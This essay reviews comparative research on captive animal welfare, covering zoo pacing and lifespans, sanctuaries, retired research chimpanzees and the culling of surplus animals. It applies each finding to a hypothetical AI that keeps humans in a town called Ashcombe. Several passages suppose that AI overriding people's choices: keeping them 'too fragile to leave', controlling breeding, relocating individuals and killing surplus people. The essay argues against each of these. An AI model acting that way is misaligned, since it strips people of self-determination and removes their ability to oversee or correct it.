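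$$\text{Cov}(\varepsilon_i, \varepsilon_j) = \sigma^2 \lambda t_{ij}$$

$\sigma^2$ sets the overall amount of unexplained variation. If $\lambda$ is 0, relatedness makes no difference, and if $\lambda$ is 1, relatedness matters as much as we would expect from the family tree.

Researchers usually measure how well a trait predicts outcomes by $R^2$, the share of the differences between species that the trait accounts for. They also remove one species at a time to check that the result doesn't depend on one unusual species. Even a robust result is only a correlation, because researchers can't change a trait such as brain size in some species and compare the outcomes.

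### Bears that pace and giraffes that chew

In 2003, Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason found that how widely a carnivore species ranges in the wild predicts pacing in captivity better than hunting does. Many people had thought that caged carnivores pace because they can't hunt. In *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (2023), Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues tried to find out which aspect of ranging widely causes the trouble, using records of 456 pacing animals from 27 species and 13,518 zoo births in 42 species. Home range size explained only 18% of the differences in time spent pacing, and it didn't predict how many of the young died.

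A better predictor was how much of its range an animal covers in a day. Bandeli and colleagues treated each home range as a circle of area $A$ and divided the distance the animal travels in a day, $d$, by the circle's circumference:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{d}{2\sqrt{\pi A}}$$

A red fox scores 1.17, so it travels farther in a day than the distance around its range. A giant panda scores 0.04, because it stays in one small area for a while and then moves to another.

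Species with low ratios paced more. The ratio explained 63% of the differences in pacing among 19 species, or 44% without polar bears, which are an extreme case. It also explained 28% of the differences in deaths before the first birthday, or 16% without polar bears. Because the researchers began with a dozen possible explanations, one weak link could easily turn up by chance. The link with deaths may have arisen that way, but the link with pacing is too strong for that to be likely.

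The distance a species walks each day made no difference to pacing. Neither did body size, energy needs or population density, once the researchers accounted for range size. So a running wheel or a slightly bigger enclosure probably wouldn't stop a bear from pacing. Bandeli and colleagues suggest that roaming animals miss deciding when to move on, encountering new things or solving problems, but their data can't show which.

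For hoofed animals, ranging doesn't seem to matter, but diet does. *Feeding, mating and animal wellbeing* (Mellor and Mason, 2023) discusses a 2022 analysis of 38 species by Lewis, Parker and colleagues. Browsers, such as giraffes, which mostly eat leaves and twigs, were more prone to habits like chewing bars and rolling their tongues than grazers, which eat grass. Browsers also seem to die prematurely. On average, female moose and giraffes in zoos reach 27% and 36% of their species' maximum lifespan, while two grazers, the black wildebeest and the Arabian oryx, reach 52% and 59%.

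Zoos often feed hay to browsers, animals that eat leaves and twigs, though it may not suit their digestion. Hay also takes less work to eat than leaves picked from between thorns, so a giraffe may be left with an unmet urge to forage. Scherer, Bingaman Lackey and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing zoo giraffe survivorship* that zoo giraffes' survival has improved over time, which suggests that better care helps. Mellor and Mason suggest that people may have domesticated sheep, cattle and horses partly because, as grazers, they were easy to keep.

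The evidence on primates comes from a single 2013 study. Species that travel farther in the wild paced more in captivity, and those that live in larger groups plucked out more of their hair.

### Clever parrots

Researchers made two opposite predictions about how intelligent animals would cope with captivity. They might cope well because they adapt easily, as large-brained birds tend to when people release them in a new country. Or they might cope badly because a cage gives them little to do.

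To test this, Mellor and colleagues surveyed the owners of 1,378 pet parrots from 50 species. They also asked about the birds' living conditions to allow for differences in care. Species with large brains for their body size were more prone to whole-body habits such as pacing and to oral habits such as biting the bars. Brain size explained 19% of the differences between species in whole-body habits and 26% in oral habits, but only 2% in feather damage.

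Among captive parrots, feather damage was more common in species whose wild food takes a lot of handling, such as insects and the nuts and seeds of trees. This explained 16% of the differences between species. Parrots may damage their feathers because they have no nuts to crack, or because their processed food lacks something they need.

Naturally sociable species were no more prone to any of these problems, which is surprising because many pet parrots live without other parrots. But the researchers had no data on the strength of the birds' bonds, so they measured sociability by the size of feeding flocks and whether the birds roost together. These measures are crude, because a bird could feed or roost among many others without having a close bond with any of them.

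Other results make it less certain that intelligence is the problem. Birdwatchers sometimes report parrots finding new ways to get food, and species with more of these reports had no more trouble in captivity. Such reports are arguably better evidence of intelligence than a large skull. Brain size also didn't predict how well 115 species bred in captivity, though breeding depends on other things too, like finding a compatible mate. Small-brained parrots might suffer just as much as large-brained ones but become listless, which an owner could mistake for calm. Mellor and colleagues think it more likely that small-brained parrots do adjust better.

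Mellor and Mason summarize what researchers had tested by 2023:

| Trait in the wild | Carnivores | Hoofed animals | Primates | Parrots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranging or traveling widely | More pacing | No effect | More pacing | No effect |
| Type of diet | No clear effect | Browsers do worse | Untested | No effect |
| Food that needs much handling | Untested | Untested | Untested | More feather damage |
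| Large groups | Untested | No effect | More hair-plucking | No added risk |
| Large brain for body size | No effect | Untested | Untested | More pacing and bar-biting |

No trait in the table predicts trouble in every group. Brain size, probably the most interesting trait for humans, has one positive result and one negative, and nobody had tested it in the group humans belong to.

### Do animals live longer in zoos?

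Most species do well in captivity. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species and found that longevity was higher in zoos for 84% of them, including all the carnivores. Longevity here means the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died.

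Short-lived, fast-breeding species gained the most from living in zoos, because zoos protect them from the predators, hunger and disease that kill most of them in the wild. Long-lived, slow-breeding species gained less, and some lived slightly shorter lives there than in the wild. The figures for long-lived species mostly reflect older zoos, however, because the researchers had to wait until nearly all the animals born in a given year had died.

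Marine mammals do much better in captivity than they used to. Tidière, Colchero and colleagues (2023), in *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*, studied 8,864 harbor seals, California sea lions, polar bears and bottlenose dolphins. Life expectancy in zoos has risen since the earliest records, in one case to 3.4 times what it was. Life expectancy at age one is now 1.65 to 3.55 times as high in zoos as in the wild. But the comparison depends on which wild animals the researchers choose. According to the review *An update on captive cetacean welfare*, dolphins in American zoos have a life expectancy of 28.2 years, significantly higher than in two of three wild populations but not the third.

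### The dispute about elephants

In 2008, Clubb, Mason and several colleagues reported in *Science* that elephants were dying far too young in European zoos. ABC News' *Elephants live longer in wild than zoos* gives the median lifespans:

| | In European zoos | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| African elephants | 16.9 years | 56 years in Kenya's Amboseli park, or 35.9 including elephants killed by people |
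| Asian elephants | 18.9 years | 41.7 years working in Myanmar's timber industry |

Calves did badly too. Scientific American's *Truncated Lives* reports that 58.3% of Asian elephants' first calves in zoos died within a year, compared with 17.4% elsewhere.

Zoos have improved since then. In July 2026, the Zoological Society of London, which runs two zoos, announced the results of a study it had led of more than 3,000 zoo elephants. Life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and 44% for males from 1960–1992 to 1992–2024 (ZSL, 2026). Zoo elephants now survive about as well as elephants in Amboseli, another Kenyan population and the Myanmar timber camps, or better. *ZIMS in Research*, published by Species360, which holds the records, links this to changes such as larger habitats, softer floors, more natural herds and better veterinary care. The researchers expect the full benefits to take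 several more decades to show because elephants live so long.

Chris Lewis works for Born Free, a charity that wants zoos to stop keeping elephants. In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, he points out that life expectancy in the study still ranges from 30 years for African males to 40 for Asian females, while some wild elephants live twice as long. This is unfair because it compares an average with exceptional lifespans, and the average human also dies decades short of the record. His better point is that fewer calves survive their first year in zoos than in the comparison populations, except among African males.

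Lewis also objects that the wild figures include elephants killed by people. Leaving out those deaths raised the 2008 median for Amboseli by 20 years. Someone deciding where an elephant would live longest today should count them, since poachers and angry farmers are real dangers. But zoos keep poachers out, so to test whether zoo life itself is healthy, we should compare zoo elephants with wild ones that died naturally. The 2026 result doesn't show that zoos would pass that test. An AI could overrate its own care in the same way by comparing the people it looks after with people in a country at war.

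The timber elephants don't live naturally either. They work for people by day, though at night they forage unsupervised in the forest and choose their own company. A zoo whose elephants live as long as they do has therefore only matched another form of captivity. The timber elephants in the 2026 comparison were born in captivity, which makes it a harder test for zoos, because those caught in the wild tend to die sooner. Lahdenperä, Mar and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants*, found that capture at age 5 raised an elephant's risk of dying in the next year by about 3 percentage points, and capture at 40 by about 6. The added risk took roughly two years to halve.

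### Long lives that aren't good ones

Polar bears live longer in zoos than in the wild, at least once they reach age one, but they are also among the zoo animals that pace the most. According to Bandeli and colleagues, pacing typically takes up about half of the observed time of the bears that do it.

Cub survival is harder to estimate. Bandeli and colleagues report that 51.7% of cubs born in zoos die within a year. In the 2023 study of marine mammals, first-year mortality since 2005 is at most 26% for each of the four species. Both figures come from the same international database, but the marine mammal study excluded animals of unrecorded sex, most of which had died in their first year. This exclusion probably explains much of the gap.

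Keepers lengthen lives mainly by preventing hunger, infection and attacks, which they can do even for a miserable animal. Animals can also live long in zoos without being healthy. Zoo king penguins live to a median of about 21 years, compared with 13.5 in the wild, but *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* reports that chemical marks on their DNA show faster aging. Great apes also tend to live longer in zoos, but many there are overweight. *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations Confirm a High Prevalence* recommends that zoos now focus on keeping apes healthy rather than on extending their lives further, as some doctors recommend for humans.

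Lifespan is still some evidence of welfare. In a preliminary analysis of 21 hoofed species, Mellor and Mason found that species with repetitive behavior reached a smaller share of their maximum lifespan in zoos, by about 7 percentage points. Stress might shorten their lives, or a poor diet might cause both the behavior and the shorter lives. Either way, something is probably wrong if animals die young despite having food, vets and no predators, though animals that live a long time may not be enjoying it.

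### Where humans fit

No comparative study of captivity includes humans, so applying these results to people is extrapolation. Even within the groups studied, the traits leave a lot unexplained. Humans are also so unusual that a researcher who included them in one of these studies might have to repeat the analysis without them to check whether they had distorted the result.

Humans have the largest brains for their body size of any mammal, by the usual measure. This predicts that humans would do badly in captivity if brain size affects us as it does parrots, but it predicts nothing if we are like carnivores. A study of other primates would be more informative than either comparison, but applying it to humans would still mean extrapolating well beyond the relative brain size of any other ape.

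*Ranging.* Humans could resemble either the species that do well in captivity or those that do badly. Suppose a band of hunter-gatherers uses 500 square kilometers over a year and its members walk 10 kilometers a day. Their ratio is about 0.13, not far above the wolf's 0.08, and Bandeli and colleagues expect wolves to pace a lot. A farmer who walks 5 kilometers a day within 10 square kilometers has a ratio of about 0.45, higher than that of the American mink, which breeds readily even on fur farms. Both are normal ways for humans to live, so an average for the species wouldn't mean much.

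*Laborious food.* Few animals work harder on their food than humans, who have long cracked nuts, dug up roots, ground grain and cooked. If humans are like parrots, living on ready meals should be bad for them. Millions of people already largely do, and few of them pull out their hair the way captive parrots pluck their feathers. But people can use their hands for other things, such as work, gardening or knitting, while a parrot in a bare cage has little to handle except its own feathers.

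Flexibility is the trait most likely to protect humans, who live in deserts and on Arctic coasts and can eat almost anything. But parrots that eat many foods or live in many habitats did no better as pets than fussier species. Monk parakeets, for example, have settled in cities far from their native South America, yet they are among the parrots most prone to repetitive behavior in captivity. A likely reason is that flexibility helps an animal only when it can act on its ideas. A parakeet in a city can nest on an electricity pylon if there are no suitable trees, but it can't change much in a cage.

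Humans, much like elephants, mature late, have few children and live a long time. *Reproductive cessation and post-reproductive lifespan in Asian elephants and pre-industrial humans* (Lahdenperä, Mar and Lummaa, 2014) compared timber elephants with women born before 1850. Among those that had at least one child or calf, 41% of the women and 9% of the elephants reached 70. Mammals with this slow pace of life tend to gain few extra years in zoos, because predators and hunger kill fewer of them in the wild. That may not hold for humans under an advanced AI, which might be able to treat the diseases of old age that no zoo vet can cure.

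Overall, humans seem more like macaws or elephants than like sheep. Some researchers think that humans domesticated themselves as they evolved, which might make them easier to keep than we would expect from their brains. Humans also vary so much that some would probably live happily under a keeper while others would show signs of distress, such as pacing.

If humans are at all like the roaming carnivores, they would need a choice of places to live more than extra space. The carnivore results suggest that an AI that saw signs of restlessness in Ashcombe would do better to build a second town, run differently, and let people move there when they wanted than to double the size of Ashcombe and add a larger park.

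## Is a sanctuary a better model than a zoo?

A second town might help Ashcombe's restless residents, but it wouldn't settle why the AI keeps people. A zoo and a sanctuary may hold the same kind of bear behind the same kind of fence, but the zoo keeps it for visitors and for the sake of its species, while the sanctuary keeps it because the bear needed somewhere to live.

The rules in the Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries' *Operations Standards* (2020) follow from that purpose. This table compares them with how zoos usually work:

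| | Zoo | Accredited sanctuary |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Mostly birth in a zoo or exchange with another zoo | Rescue or donation, with no trade in animals |
| Breeding | Planned, to maintain the zoo population | None on purpose, except to release endangered species |
| Visitors | Central to the zoo's work and income | Escorted tours only, with no touching of wild animals |
| Departure | Often to another zoo that needs the animal for breeding | Only in the animal's lifelong interest, such as release into the wild |

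Under accreditation standards, sanctuary staff may not change feeding times to put on a show, and animals must be able to get away from visitors. To protect the animals if the keeper fails, a sanctuary also needs enough money for three months of basic care, a plan for replacing its director and, if it rents its land, a plan for moving the animals in case it loses the lease.

Zoos can still do a lot for a species. The Arabian oryx had died out in the wild by 1972, and it lives there again because zoos bred it. An AI with a zoo's aims might be very good at preventing human extinction. But it might also move a woman to another continent, away from everyone she knew, because the population there lacked her genes.

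In practice, the distinction between sanctuaries and zoos is less clear. Anyone can call a place a sanctuary, including the owners of petting zoos and hunting camps, as Donaldson and Kymlicka point out in *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries* (2015). Accreditation is voluntary, and the Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries' *2025 Impact Snapshot* (2026) lists only 16 new certifications for the year. Even good sanctuaries need donors, so some choose which animals to rescue partly based on what they want visitors to see.

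### Retiring the research chimpanzees

For decades, American researchers used chimpanzees to study diseases such as hepatitis and HIV. In 2000, Congress passed a law that set up a sanctuary system for chimpanzees that researchers no longer needed. Chimp Haven in Louisiana won the contract to run it in 2002, according to Lincoln Park Zoo's *Zoo Partner Chimp Haven Receives Final Alamogordo Chimps*. The original law let researchers take retired animals back in some circumstances, until Congress made retirement permanent in 2007.

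The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, announced in 2015 that it would stop supporting biomedical research on chimpanzees. It made all the chimpanzees it owned eligible for retirement, and from 2017 it moved an average of 36 a year to Chimp Haven.

Nobody seriously proposed sending the laboratory chimpanzees to Africa. Release can work for chimpanzees that have spent less of their lives with people. A sanctuary in the Republic of the Congo released 37 orphans between 1996 and 2001, and most survived. But a chimpanzee that grew up in a laboratory has never learned to find food in a forest or deal with wild neighbors, and some carry viruses that researchers gave them. In Clare Palmer's view, people who make an animal dependent owe it care, which for these chimpanzees means care for life because their dependence is permanent.

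NIH thought some of the chimpanzees were too frail for the trip to Louisiana, so in 2019 it decided to leave a group at the Alamogordo Primate Facility, on an air force base in New Mexico. Animal welfare groups sued over 35 of them. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Kathleen Conlee of the Humane Society argued that even a healthy chimpanzee can die of a heart attack at 16, so that risk was no reason to keep the animals in laboratories. Chimp Haven's three oldest residents were all 61 at the time.

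Species Unite's *The last government-owned chimpanzees in US laboratories will finally be moved* reports that a judge ruled NIH's refusal to move the chimpanzees unlawful, but 23 were still at Alamogordo in November 2024. NIH then reversed its decision because more than half of the caregivers there expected to retire by the following July (Michigan Public, 2024). By April 2025, 21 chimpanzees had arrived at Chimp Haven, and five had joined existing groups (Greenfieldboyce, NPR, 2025).

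A few NIH chimpanzees stayed behind in Texas, some because they had bonded with one too ill to travel. On November 18, 2026, NIH announced that it would move its last chimpanzees from a laboratory there. The American Anti-Vivisection Society's *Last of NIH chimps headed for sanctuary* (2026) reports that there are 33 of them. Species Unite expects the move in 2027, 12 years after NIH ended its chimpanzee research.

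NIH may have sincerely believed the move was too risky, since a long journey and the loss of familiar people are both hard on an old animal. But when the caregivers decided to leave, NIH judged the same journey worth the risk. "Too frail to move" was therefore partly a judgment about how good it was to stay, and the chimpanzees couldn't give their own view. A 90-year-old hospital patient can say that she wants to spend her last months at home. Her doctors may warn her that the drive could kill her, but they can't keep her in the hospital for that reason. An AI that considered people too fragile to leave its care should also have to let them decide.

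### When carers run everything

The Federation's standards require a grievance procedure, but only for staff and volunteers. Donaldson and Kymlicka think this sort of gap is typical. They compare sanctuaries for farmed animals to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called *total institutions*, places such as asylums, orphanages and prisons where people live cut off from the rest of society and administrators run every part of their lives.

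Sociologists find that such places can provide food, shelter and health care reasonably well. But their routines suit the staff as much as the residents, who have few ways to challenge them. Kindness can make this harder to notice, because people who spend all day looking after others don't think of themselves as oppressive.

Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish *micro-agency*, making everyday choices within a way of life that someone else has set, from *macro-agency*, choosing between ways of life. A sheep in a typical sanctuary can choose where to lie down, but not whether to live with sheep or with cows. Ashcombe's 40 choirs offer plenty of micro-agency.

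Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that a refugee camp may need strict rules because its residents expect to leave, but sanctuaries call themselves "forever homes." They argue that Botton Village in Yorkshire is a better model. About 150 of its 280 residents have intellectual disabilities. Those residents live with host families, work on the farm or in the café, and help decide how the village runs. The others live there as neighbors, not as paid carers.

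Donaldson and Kymlicka want sanctuaries to give animals more room and then adapt the rules to what the animals do. At the Pig Preserve in Tennessee, about 100 pigs live on 100 acres and form their own groups. According to the Preserve, pigs that were aggressive at other sanctuaries often calm down there, which suggests that crowding caused the aggression.

Sanctuaries have practical reasons for their restrictions. A cow can trample a hen, infections can pass between species, and chicken feed makes cows ill. A sanctuary that spends money on more space for ten pigs can't use it to rescue another ten from slaughter. Donaldson and Kymlicka suggest building shelters and feeding stations that only hens can enter. These would protect hens from trampling and keep cows away from chicken feed, but wouldn't solve the problem of cost. They admit that some risks would remain, since a hen that has learned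 to roost in a tree may refuse to come down at night when predators are about.

An advanced AI could probably afford the extra land a sanctuary needs, so cost would be a weak argument against one. But the AI could always appeal to safety, because almost anything people enjoy is a little dangerous.

A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Alasdair Cochrane, who argues that animals can't form and revise their own idea of a good life, so humans may make the big decisions for them as long as their basic interests are met. That might justify choosing a sheep's companions, but it can't justify an AI doing the same to people, because people do form and revise such ideas.

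### Four days at VINE

VINE Sanctuary in Vermont comes close to what Donaldson and Kymlicka want. In April 2018, eight researchers spent four days there watching the animals, helping with chores and talking to the staff. More than 600 animals of about 18 species lived on its 100 acres, and many could mix freely. Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox, in *Animal Agency in Community* (2020), describe several ways in which the animals influenced how the place worked:

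- Two chickens recovered in the infirmary and then refused to leave, so it became their home.
- Many of the cows can switch between the shared yard and a half-wild herd in the hills by waiting at a gate until someone opens it.
- Staff usually keep frail cows on easier ground, but they let one join the hill herd because she kept showing that she wanted to.
- Staff used to approach birds in the open for daily health checks. Because of how the birds reacted, they now check them as they leave the coop.

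The animals also affected each other. VINE takes in former fighting roosters, and it once had so many that co-founder pattrice jones thought it felt "like a prison yard." The staff brought in 90 hens, and the bullying eased almost overnight, partly because the hens preferred the gentler roosters. The hens had no say in this, and an AI that moved 90 women into a violent town to calm the men would be using them, even if the violence eased.

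VINE still limits its animals a good deal. Staff shut in a rooster that can't protect himself from predators, and they sterilize some animals as a last resort. The hill cows have a large range, but jones thinks they would happily go beyond the fence.

The visit showed that large and small animals can share a space with few injuries, at least at one unusual sanctuary. It couldn't show that they are happier there than elsewhere, because the researchers didn't study another sanctuary. They also relied on stories from staff who believe in the approach. Donaldson had already presented VINE as a model in 2015, and two of the researchers disclosed that they had donated to it.

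Some of the interpretations are generous too. A horned cow named Equinox kept looking up from his food to watch the visitors. The researchers concluded that he was guarding the herd, but he may just have been more nervous than the others.

### What a sanctuary for humans would lack

Suppose that Ashcombe's AI keeps people for their own sake, wants nothing from them, never puts them on show, and has stored enough food to last for years if it breaks down. It would meet most of the Federation's standards, but its residents would be less protected than sanctuary animals in one respect. Accredited sanctuaries must protect staff who report poor animal care, so an employee can speak up for a neglected bear. Ashcombe has no staff apart from the AI, so there is no employee to report it if it neglects a resident.

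The residents can speak for themselves, but the sanctuary model doesn't require the keeper to act on what they say. Donaldson and Kymlicka list excuses that carers give for restricting animals, including "You should see what we rescued them from." If the AI had ended a war, it could give the retired engineer that answer every time she wrote about the flood wall. The answer would be true but irrelevant to where the wall should go. Her dependence on the AI wouldn't justify excluding her either, since the residents of Botton Village depend on others and still help to run the place.

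A war might justify strict rules for a while, as in a refugee camp. But if the AI alone decided when the emergency was over, it would, like NIH, be judging whether those in its care were fit to leave. It could also keep them unfit by doing everything for them. If it meant the arrangement to be temporary, it would have to teach people to run the bakery, then the water supply and eventually the power station, and let someone else judge when they were ready.

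The killer whale Keiko, who starred in the film *Free Willy*, spent about two decades in captivity. After years of preparation he swam from Iceland to Norway in 2002, but he sought out human company there and died the next year. People who had grown up in an AI's care would also be badly prepared for independence, but they could learn from books, from each other and from the AI itself, so the AI could hardly claim that it was too late to release them.

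Anyone who wanted to leave sooner would need somewhere to go. Moving to a second town run by the same AI would be more like a transfer between sanctuaries than a release. If the AI controlled all the farmland and fresh water, everyone might stay even if every gate were open. So the AI would have to leave some land, water and tools outside its control.

Some people would stay in a sanctuary even if they could leave. Donaldson and Kymlicka describe three turkeys who could fly over the fence of a small sanctuary in Ontario. The staff removed their eggs to prevent breeding, and one of the females eventually nested outside. She came back with a chick, stayed for a while, and then left with the chick and the other female to join a wild flock. The male stayed and became devoted to two ducks.

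The female turkeys would have been safer at the sanctuary, and nobody knows what happened to them. People who left Ashcombe might also live shorter lives, but unlike the turkeys, they would know they were giving up an excellent hospital.

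## May a keeper decide who breeds and who dies?

Nearly all keepers control breeding, as the Ontario sanctuary did when it removed its turkeys' eggs. Captive animals that breed freely and rarely die young soon run out of room. Other zoos are often full too, and releasing animals takes safe habitat and years of preparation.

Some animals are surplus because of their sex. A herd of giraffes needs only one breeding male, but about half of all calves are male. In some endangered species, including lemurs and elephants, zoos get too many births of one sex, according to the University of Bath. Small populations also risk inbreeding. *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos* (Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2026) covers 774 mammal populations in North American and European zoos, most of which had fewer than 150 living animals in 2023.

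### How zoos control breeding

To limit inbreeding, zoos share *studbooks*, which record each animal's parents. A coordinator uses them to calculate an animal's *mean kinship*, or how closely it is related to the whole population:

$$mk_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_{ij}$$

$N$ is the number of animals, and $f_{ij}$ is the chance that a copy of a gene picked at random from animal $i$ and one from animal $j$ both come from the same ancestral copy. For a brother and sister with unrelated parents, it is 1/4. Animal $i$'s mean kinship is the average of $f_{ij}$ over all $N$ animals. Coordinators prefer to breed animals with low mean kinship because their genes are rare, so a healthy animal with many relatives may never breed.

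Keepers can separate males from females, but this leaves social animals with less company. American zoos mostly use contraception instead. Kaufman (2012) reports in *Zoos ask* that chimpanzees take human birth control pills, giraffes get hormones in their feed, and grizzly bears have implants in their forelegs.

Some hormonal contraceptives stimulate the uterus and mammary glands of carnivores, which can lead to tumors. Asa (2013) explains that a newer implant seemed safer because it shuts down the animal's own sex hormones. Going without breeding for long periods can also be harmful. In white rhinoceroses, it seems to age the reproductive organs early, and one pregnancy seems to prevent this (*The Effect of Long Non-Reproductive Periods on the Genital Health*).

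The last option is to kill surplus animals. In 2012, Copenhagen Zoo said it put down 20 to 30 exotic animals a year, including hippos and occasionally chimpanzees, according to Science News' *Why was Marius, the euthanized giraffe, ever born?* The review *Individuals Matter* quotes an estimate from *Le Monde* of 3,000 to 5,000 animals a year across Europe.

### Contraception or culling?

Many European zoos let animals breed and raise their young, then kill the offspring they can't place. The European Association of Zoos and Aquaria defends this partly on welfare grounds. Its *Position Statement on Management Euthanasia/Culling* (2023) argues that long breaks from breeding can damage a female's health, and that raising young is among the most important and complex things an animal does. It adds that welfare science treats "lack of life as a neutral position."

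Defenders of contraception reply that it lets males and females live together without producing young that keepers have no room for, and that nobody has to kill a healthy animal. The Saint Louis Zoo, which tracks the safety of contraceptives used in more than 600 species, considers them safe in many zoos.

Raising young is plausibly good for animals in itself, since parents of many species spend much of their time on it. But the clearest evidence that breeding benefits them concerns physical health. Schiffmann (2025) cites several studies of health problems in females that don't reproduce, while it is much harder to show that an animal misses having young. Even if animals do miss it, culling kills the offspring for the parent's benefit.

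The claim about lack of life doesn't show that an animal loses nothing when it is killed. If being dead counts as zero, killing a giraffe that would have had 15 more good years replaces something positive with zero. Killing an animal could still be justified if its remaining life would have been bad, or if another animal would gain more from the space.

### Marius the giraffe

On February 9, 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy 18-month-old giraffe, with a bolt gun. Staff dissected him in front of visitors, including children, and fed the meat to the lions. The zoo explained that his genes were already common in the European breeding program and that its herd had no place for him.

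*Giraffe Killing at Copenhagen Zoo Sparks Global Outrage* (Smith, 2014) reports that over 27,000 people had signed a petition asking the zoo to delay killing Marius, a giraffe, until someone found him a home. Wildlife parks in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands had offered to take him, and the British one had space for another male. Bengt Holst, the zoo's scientific director, said that castrating Marius wouldn't have helped, because a giraffe with rarer genes would make better use of his place.

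So Marius had somewhere to live but was of no use to the breeding program. Holst also said that animals should have a good life, however short. By that standard the zoo may have treated Marius well until it killed him, but the standard would allow a keeper to kill any animal at any age.

### The Nuremberg baboons

Nuremberg Zoo had fewer alternatives. By July 2025, it had 43 Guinea baboons in an enclosure designed for 25 adults, and they were injuring each other more often than wild baboons do. Its *Baboon Population Management* lists what the zoo had tried. Only two zoos had taken baboons since 2011, 16 in all. The zoo stopped using contraceptives in 2018 because they had left females permanently infertile. It had found no safe place in West Africa to release the animals. It also asked a sanctuary in Wales about its facilities, but the sanctuary's director called the questions insulting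 and didn't answer.

On July 29, 2025, Nuremberg Zoo killed 12 baboons, chosen partly by age and sex, and later fed some of the meat to its lions and tigers. That left 26 adults and five young. Nuremberg Zoo (2025) said that expanding the enclosure again would take space from other endangered species, such as gorillas and harpy eagles. It wants the baboons to keep breeding, so it may have to kill some again.

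The German Animal Welfare Federation's *Baboon killing* accuses the zoo of using conservation as an excuse, since nobody plans to release these baboons. The zoo replies that a reserve population could supply animals for release if safe habitat becomes available. Prosecutors received nearly 800 criminal complaints and were still investigating a year after the killing (Walsroder Zeitung's *Ein Jahr nach der Pavian-Tötung in Nürnberg* (2026)).

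### Are zoo animals getting too old?

Meireles and colleagues argue that zoos should cull more. They found that the share of old animals rose between 1970 and 2023, while the share of young ones fell. The proportion of breeding females fell in 49% of the North American populations and 68% of the European ones. If few animals are breeding, an epidemic or a run of infertile pairs can wipe out a small population.

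The trend looks solid, but the data don't include why animals died or how much space zoos had. Without that information, the data can't show how much of the aging comes from contraception and how much from better care, or whether culling would work better than other remedies. All but one of the researchers work for zoos or are closely involved with them, and one is at Copenhagen Zoo. Nuremberg's director, Dag Encke, had already co-written a 2024 article calling for more culling.

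In the University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos*, one researcher says that zoos don't need "a collection of geriatric animals." An old giraffe's age is a problem for the breeding program, but with good care the giraffe may be perfectly content.

### Does it matter who the mate is?

Studbook coordinators choose partners by their genes, but the animals may prefer others. In 2011, Simon Griffith and two colleagues paired female Gouldian finches with males they preferred or with males they didn't. Females with unpreferred partners had three to four times as much of a stress hormone in their blood as the other females. The difference appeared within 12 hours and lasted for weeks. Giant pandas are also more likely to mate and have cubs with partners they have shown they prefer, especially if the preference is mutual. That helps zoos, but having more cubs doesn't prove that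 the pandas are happier.

Mellor and Mason propose three hypotheses that researchers could test by comparing species. Being unable to choose a mate may be worst for species that are naturally choosy, being unable to mate may be worst for species that mate often, and having few partners may be worst for species that normally have many.

So far the evidence across species is confusing. Among hoofed animals, promiscuous species showed more repetitive behavior in captivity, but diet might explain this. Males of polygamous species also die younger in zoos than males of monogamous ones, but competing for females may wear them out. It is therefore reasonable to think choosing a mate matters to some animals, but nobody knows how many.

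### Neutering pets

The case for controlling breeding is probably strongest for pets and sanctuary animals. Shelters kill large numbers of healthy cats and dogs because nobody wants them, and a cat can have several litters before an owner finds homes for the first. Neutering also reduces sexual behavior and territorial aggression in male dogs (*Reversible Contraception in Males*), but it can cause harm, such as a higher risk of joint disease in some large breeds. Norwegian law generally doesn't allow owners to neuter dogs just for convenience, which suggests that there are other ways to prevent strays.

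Sanctuaries don't breed animals, because each birth would take a place from an animal that needs rescue. They aren't trying to keep a species going, so they have no reason to produce surplus young and then kill them.

A cat can't use contraception, plan a family or understand that her kittens may end up in a shelter, so her owner has to decide for her. As far as anyone can tell, she won't later regret not having kittens. Humans can make these decisions and understand their consequences, and they can regret not having children.

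### What people are owed

In 1968, a United Nations conference in Tehran declared that parents have a basic right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when. A 1979 convention on women's rights gives women and men equal rights to make that decision, and a 1994 conference in Cairo added that people must be able to make it without discrimination, coercion or violence. Forced sterilization and forced pregnancy can be crimes against humanity under the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

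China broke this standard on the largest scale. From 1980, it limited many couples to one child, though rural families often got exceptions. Officials enforced the limits with heavy fines, forced abortions and sterilizations. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilized about 20 million people, mostly women.

It is unclear how many births the policy prevented, because fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three in 1979. An earlier, partly coercive campaign had pushed for later marriage and fewer children. Many parents wanted a son and aborted girls, and by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, when the normal figure is about 105. Like Nuremberg's zookeepers, the government found it harder to restart births than to stop them. China has allowed two children since 2016 and three since 2021, but annual births fell from nearly 18 million in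 2016 to about 9 million in 2023.

### Would the zoos' arguments work on humans?

An AI might say there is no room for more people, and eventually this could be true. If Ashcombe's population grew by 1% a year, its 10,000 people would become about 210 million in a thousand years. But birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to keep the population steady without immigration, and an AI would have centuries to warn people before they ran out of room.

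"No room" may also mean that the keeper wants the space for something else, as Nuremberg wanted space for its gorillas. An AI that covered farmland with data centers couldn't fairly blame the resulting shortage on births. A real shortage might justify some limit on births if nothing milder worked, but people should set the limit themselves and apply it equally to everyone. Even then, the shortage wouldn't justify an AI choosing who may have children or sterilizing anyone.

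Killing surplus people would be worse still. Nuremberg Zoo points out that its baboons didn't know what a gun was, but people would, and everyone in Ashcombe would wonder who was next. Even if the AI killed people secretly and painlessly, it would take away everything they still hoped to do.

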